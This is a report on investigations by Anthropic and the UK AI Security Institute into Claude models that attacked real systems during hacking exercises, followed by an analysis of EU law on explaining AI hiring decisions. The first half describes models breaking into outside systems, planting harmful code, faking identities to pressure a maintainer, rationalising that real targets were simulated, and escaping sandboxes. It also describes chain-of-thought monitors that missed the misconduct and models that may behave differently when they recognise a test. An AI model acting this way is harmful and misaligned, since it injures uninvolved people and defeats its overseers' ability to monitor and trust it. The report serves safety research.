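Anthropic's September report concerned four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, they did.

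In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and altered its user records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its own target had shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered someone else's system after accidentally making its target unreachable.

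The first explanation, in July, was that Mythos 5 had published the software "believing it was part of a simulation", as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. The model had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

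Models believing they were in a simulation could not have explained all the incidents, because Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. Anthropic instead proposed two dispositions. *Biased reasoning* is a tendency to interpret evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. This changed the question from why a model took one action to what the models tend to do when they meet an obstacle in a task.

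### How Anthropic tested the explanation

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described what it encountered as simulated in 72% of its actions and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. But the model could recognise the evidence outside the task. When the researchers showed the same computer outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems.

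Written reasoning can also mislead people who use it to monitor a model. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions in the incident. When the researchers showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

Next, the researchers interrupted the transcripts with questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, about 15% did. Acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so they are poor evidence of any settled belief.

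The most informative method was resampling, a counterfactual experiment in which the researchers edited a transcript and let the model continue from that point. For Opus 4.7, they varied the evidence the model had found about the company.

| Evidence added | Share of runs that engaged the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record of an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
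| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

These figures include runs that only read pages or data. They suggest that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission without examining that assumption, since evidence about permission changed its conduct but evidence of a real business did not.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with realistic details, up from about 11% without them. It went beyond the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those details. When told outright that the system was on the public internet, it did not use its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

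The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in the transcript, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

In one transcript, the research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays lasting up to ten actions, so a single transcript can be misleading. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its choices were closely related, it might never stop. Anthropic did not know which assumption was closer to the truth.

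Internal analysis added little evidence. Natural-language autoencoders produced texts indicating a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had written that the environment was simulated. They gave a stable indication of rationalisation for 103 of its 2,430 answers to follow-up questions. In those 103 answers the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" might only describe the visible text. Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own. The evidence for the two dispositions therefore comes mainly from behaviour under altered conditions, although the aim was to explain something inside the models.

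### What the developer knew beforehand

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both tendencies. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after describing it as unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's statement that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from Mythos Preview.

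Even so, Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and showed mixed signs of being simulated and real. The company had also not been tracking biased reasoning closely.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Mild biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the training did not seem to reward it directly. The removal of some impossible tasks, in which the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure, probably contributed. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on these tasks but released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic's tests at the time showed only a small decline in alignment, within the usual variation between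 training runs. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

### The UK institute's separate incident

Around the time of Anthropic's first disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, discovered an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI had run hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

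Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, involved unsanctioned action. Unlike Anthropic's partner, UK AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, so a second organisation had seen similar conduct from the same model under different conditions. But the two settings were still similar, because both organisations had given the model difficult hacking tasks with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. UK AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

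Working for UK AISI in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the worst run with simulated responses (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model resumed from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

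Anthropic found that one flat statement was enough to stop Mythos 5 from using its original route. UK AISI's result may have differed because of where the information was placed. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while UK AISI put its details in a summary of past work, and Anthropic's own reminders became less effective within a few turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use these too. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This supports biased reasoning as the explanation, because random mistakes would have favoured each conclusion some of the time. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model compared, including less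 capable Claude models.

### Whether a model's record carries over

Both organisations then built simulated scenarios to compare models. A model could solve Anthropic's hacking exercise only by breaking the rules, and the automated tester tried to bring out bad behaviour. A second set of scenarios, about ordinary software and data work, tested whether a model would try to leave its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay. UK AISI wrote 100 hacking scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

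| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attempted delivery in UK AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not reported |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

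Mythos 5 did badly in all three, which is the best evidence that it had a real tendency of some kind. For the other models, the first column predicts the second poorly. Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm more often than Sonnet 4.6 in the hacking exercise but never tried to leave its sandbox, whereas Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the first two columns is exactly zero (1 would mean identical orders and −1 reversed orders). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the precise order. But a deployer could not have used one column to choose a safer model for the other kind of work.

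The rates do not carry over between tests either. Mythos 5.1's rates in the two hacking tests, 33% and 0.3%, differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the gap comes from what the testers counted. Anthropic's measure includes faking an identity or deceiving someone, while UK AISI's column covers only attempts to deliver the code. Mythos 5 had high rates in other hacking scenarios but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, where the instructions stated that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count.

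The newer models' improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 suggested that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

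Anthropic has some evidence that training has an effect. It gave one copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, then compared that copy with the released version in 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released version about 4.1. Since the scenarios were simulated, the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising a test.

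### A real tendency or a label fitted afterwards

On one reading of these incidents, Anthropic had identified real dispositions but measured them badly. Its descriptions of earlier models already included recklessness. An ordinary lack of ability would not account for fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognising evidence that the working model had explained away. It would also be surprising for general training in respecting limits to reduce "biased reasoning" if the term were only a name for what happened in these incidents.

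On the other reading, the labels summarise the incidents without explaining them. Molière mocked a doctor who said that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "Recklessness", defined as continuing with a task despite possible harm, is nearly as circular when used to explain why a model continued with a harmful task. The labels are also flexible enough to cover both Mythos 5, which explained away evidence that its target was real, and Opus 4.7, which accepted that the target was real and assumed it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and it tried to abandon the task eight times before and during its search for other targets.

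The biased-reasoning scores fit poorly with the first reading. Anthropic created that evaluation after the incidents, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored worse on it than Mythos 5. Yet those three models caused severe harm in 21–39% of runs of the hacking exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the best scores, below 2 on average, but caused severe harm more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. A defender of the first reading could plausibly reply that conduct depends on ability as well as disposition, so a weaker model may reason just as badly and do less damage. In that case, the score alone does not predict conduct.

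A narrow version of the first reading seems right. Two organisations observed that Mythos 5 had a strong tendency to continue beyond the limits of hacking tasks when it was obstructed. It is still unknown whether "biased reasoning" refers to something that would also affect a loan office, because nobody has published a forecast of that kind and then checked it.

Suppose a lender plans to use an agent to complete loan files. Before anyone tries it, an auditor scores several models for biased reasoning and recklessness on unrelated work and publishes three predictions:

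1. A model with a high score for biased reasoning will call a payslip suspicious when it sees the payslip alone, but will accept it when it is the last document needed to finish a file.
2. A model with a high score for recklessness will submit the file even after writing that the payslip may be forged.
3. An instruction to reject doubtful documents will work better when it arrives with the file than when it came many steps earlier.

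Someone else then writes the files and runs the models without knowing their scores. Some files should contain no suspicious documents, so that a model which rejects everything does not look careful. The auditor also needs a baseline forecast that uses no dispositions, such as one based on each model's ability and its overall rate of misconduct in earlier tests. If the scores predict the models' conduct better than this baseline does, in lending and then in several other unfamiliar uses, the dispositions are real enough to rely on. If the scores add nothing, the labels describe little beyond the incidents that Anthropic investigated.

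UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its public release, OpenAI's model made more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors. Across 100 scenarios, it tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. That ranking could serve as a forecast of the models' conduct in real hacking exercises. But GPT-6 Astra also correctly stated in 89% of the runs that the results it received were fabricated, so the ranking may not hold where the results are real.

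## What a person affected by one output can be told

Even an accurate forecast of what a model tends to do would not let Rudin's prisoner work out whether an error had raised his own score. In Chalmers's terms, an account of dispositions is useful mainly to theorists, not ordinary people. A single case shows how much of it also helps the person affected.

Suppose an employer gives a general-purpose model a job advertisement and has it answer "invite" or "reject" for each application. The model screens 10,000 applications in a year, and a 58-year-old woman it rejected asks why.

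### A gap between two groups

Of the 10,000 applications, 5,000 come from people over 50. The model rejects 3,200 of these (64%) and 3,000 of the rest (60%). The gap is four percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This supports the group-level claim that the model rejects older applicants more often. To establish that age is the reason, someone would also have to show that the two groups' applications were otherwise alike.

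Even then, the gap would not explain why the model rejected this applicant. The model rejected 3,200 older applicants. At the younger group's rate, it would have rejected 3,000, so 200 of the rejections, or one in 16, are extra. The totals do not show whether hers is one of them. The model may have raised the chance of rejection by four percentage points for every older applicant, or by an average of 40 points for the one in ten who gave a graduation year and not at all for the rest. Both patterns produce the same gap, so a larger sample would not show which one occurred.

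The gap can still help her in court. Under EU law on discrimination at work, facts that suggest discrimination can oblige the employer to prove that there was none, so she might win without learning the reason for her own result. Looking for a similar gap by ethnicity or health requires sensitive personal data. Providers of high-risk AI systems were already allowed to use such data to detect bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models.

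### Editing one application

A counterfactual experiment on an applicant's own application comes closer to giving her a reason, because it measures how the model tends to respond to that application instead of averaging over thousands. The employer runs the model 1,000 times on the application as she sent it, then 1,000 times on each of three edited versions.

| Version of the application | Share of runs that reject it |
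|---|---|
| As submitted | 70% |
| Graduation year removed | 40% |
| Certificate named in the advertisement added | 15% |
| Hobby removed | 69% |

The missing certificate raised her chance of rejection the most, and the graduation year also raised it considerably. The one-point difference for the hobby could be due to chance.

The experiment would be almost worthless with one run of each version, because rerunning the same text produces an invitation 30% of the time. An employer who removed the year and saw "invite" could not tell whether the year had mattered. With 30 runs of each version, the number CHIVE used, 21 rejections against 12 would put the effect of the year anywhere from 6 to 54 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rejection rates, the range would narrow to 26 to 34 points. Testing many edits also makes a false finding more likely. If someone tests 20 irrelevant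 changes and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a cause.

No number of further runs can establish what made the difference in her case, because the employer ran the model only once. In 100 pairs of runs, each with the original and a version without the graduation year, the model might reject the original 70 times and the edited version 40 times. At least 30 of the 70 rejections would then be paired with an invitation, and as many as 60 could be. The chance that the year made the difference for her is therefore between 43% and 86%. A court could not determine from these rates whether the year more likely than not made the difference.

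The explanation the employer can truthfully give her depends partly on a software setting. The employer could remove the variation by setting the model to give its most probable answer every time. The model would then always reject the original and always invite her if the year was missing, so the year would be decisive.

The choice of model can be just as arbitrary, because equally accurate models (a "Rashomon set") can decide the same person's case differently. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They propose retraining a model several times, measuring how often the versions disagree about each person, and having people review the contested cases. An employer cannot retrain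 a large general-purpose model, but it can run the same job application through the model repeatedly. If the results split 70–30, a recruiter has good reason to read the application.

### Causes and justifications

The applicant can act on the results of the experiment by getting the certificate and complaining about the graduation year. But she learns from them only what caused the rejection. A points table would also have given her a standard that the employer had adopted beforehand, so she could have asked whether it was fair and whether the employer had applied it correctly.

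An employer that looks for the causes of a rejection afterwards has not yet claimed that any of them was a good reason. It could justify the rejection by adding that the advertisement required the certificate. But then a simple rule, "no certificate, no interview", would have been enough, and the model would have broken it in the 30% of runs where it invited the applicant. This favours using a transparent model wherever an employer has declared that it screens applicants.

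Edits can also mislead, because removing a graduation year hides the applicant's age but may also hide how long she has worked in the field. To separate the two effects, the employer would need more versions that keep the experience and change only the signs of age.

### Rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights over automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that information included an explanation of an individual decision.

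The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

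The ruling comes close to endorsing the edited applications as a form of explanation, but it concerned a credit score and did not consider a model that gives different answers about the same file. The GDPR right is also weaker if a recruiter reviews the model's recommendations, because the decision may no longer be solely automated. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as the decision if the recipient relies on it heavily.

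The AI Act's right to an explanation applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system and that significantly affect someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, noted that the article adds less if the GDPR already contains such a right, but argued that it could still be useful.

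The Act does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. The table of edited applications would probably meet that standard, but the statement "the model considered your experience and qualifications" would not.

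### Intended purpose as a legal category

Article 86 protects the applicant only if the system is high-risk. That depends on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The law therefore starts from something like a fixed decision, and duties about accuracy, oversight and explanation follow once somebody has named the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, and gives hiring as an example of a decision whose fairness is hard to assess when nobody can find out why a system made it.

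The provider of a general-purpose assistant may not have mentioned hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, still treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising or examples promote those uses. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes this as effectively a presumption, and notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment in their marketing. Another firm, Arthur Cox, reports that under the draft a system remains high-risk even if a person is involved in the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

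A provider can still avoid the high-risk classification by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials. An employer that screens applicants with the system anyway changes the system's intended purpose and takes over the provider's duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use. The applicant may therefore have to get her explanation from an employer that is fully responsible for the system but has no right to help from the company that built it.

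Companies can also argue that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that letting companies choose how to measure risk invites "risk hacking", in which they put their own systems in too low a risk category.

The GDPR applies today, but most of the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. Although it is outside the chapter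 that contains the postponed obligations, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk was also postponed.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts high-risk systems from the rules if they are already on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

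### The Code of Practice and its propensities

The model underlying the hiring tool is subject to different rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

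The Code of Practice of July 2025 offers providers a voluntary way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists ten propensities that providers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive
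4. a tendency to hallucinate, spread misinformation or obscure sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness, meaning too little regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or for the protected interests of those affected
8. harmful resistance to having its goals changed, "goal-pursuing" or power-seeking
9. collusion with other AI models or systems
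10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

Regulators have thus partly adopted the view that dispositions deserve attention, and the older applicants suspect discriminatory bias. But the chapter names only four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, and the chapter mentions discrimination as an example. However, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a hiring bias that a much weaker model could share would probably not qualify.

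Public tests cover the list unevenly. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capability or propensity they tested. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability, leaving about 7% for everything else. The study did not cover developers' private tests, and most of its benchmarks were general exams not designed for this purpose.

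The applicant would learn little even from a thorough assessment. Under the chapter, providers should give evaluators access to a model's internal activations where appropriate, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the chapter for requiring providers to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The chapter gives no rights to a person whom a model has rejected.

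### People outside both sets of rules

Article 86 applies only when a deployer makes a decision with AI in one of the listed uses. Suppose a man who has lost his job asks an assistant at home how long he has to bring a claim. It gives him the wrong deadline, and he loses the right to sue. The Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer, and the only decision was his own. The developer may have assessed the model's tendency to hallucinate, but Article 86 does not entitle the man to an explanation of the answer he received.

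An agent can also affect people without anyone deciding anything about them. Suppose a manager asks an office agent to arrange interviews for 15 applicants. The agent finds only 12 free slots and drops the three applicants whose replies were hardest to interpret. It might be high-risk under the draft guidelines if the provider sold it for every kind of office work. But Article 86 covers decisions that the employer takes on the basis of an output, and here the manager may not know that the agent dropped anyone. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept harmful code was in a similar position, because the agent's actions affected them although no organisation had made a decision about them.

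The Act's accuracy requirements are also hard to apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct allocation to measure its accuracy against.

### Whether the gap needs filling

The best argument for new rights is that these people may lose as much as the rejected applicant and have less chance of finding out why. The man with the wrong deadline has the conversation, but the three applicants do not know that an agent was involved, and the developer and the AI Office hold the evidence about its dispositions. An organisation may also benefit under the present rules from never declaring a use, because a declared screening tool brings duties that may not apply to an office assistant.

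Opponents can reply that people need protection from harm more than they need explanations, and that other safeguards provide it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and courts can order the company to disclose evidence. Testing can prevent the same error from affecting thousands of people, whereas one person receives an explanation after the damage is done. A user can also check advice with a lawyer, and an employer can have someone review an agent's work.

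Product liability works well for physical injury. The directive also covers damaged property and lost data, but not a missed interview or a purely financial loss. Testing reduces the number of people harmed but doesn't help those who are still harmed. Human checking works only if someone knows there is something to check and is willing to overrule the model. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's study were unwilling to do so.

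A duty to keep the input, the deployer's instructions, the model version and its settings would be a narrower remedy than a general right to explanation. An affected person could then ask the organisation, or an independent body, to use these records to run a counterfactual experiment. Computing costs would be low, as they were for CHIVE. The AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and lawmakers could extend this duty to agents that act on other people's affairs. Private conversations need different treatment, because storing all of them would create a new risk to users. The user could keep the transcript instead, and the developer would only have to keep the old model available long enough to run it again.
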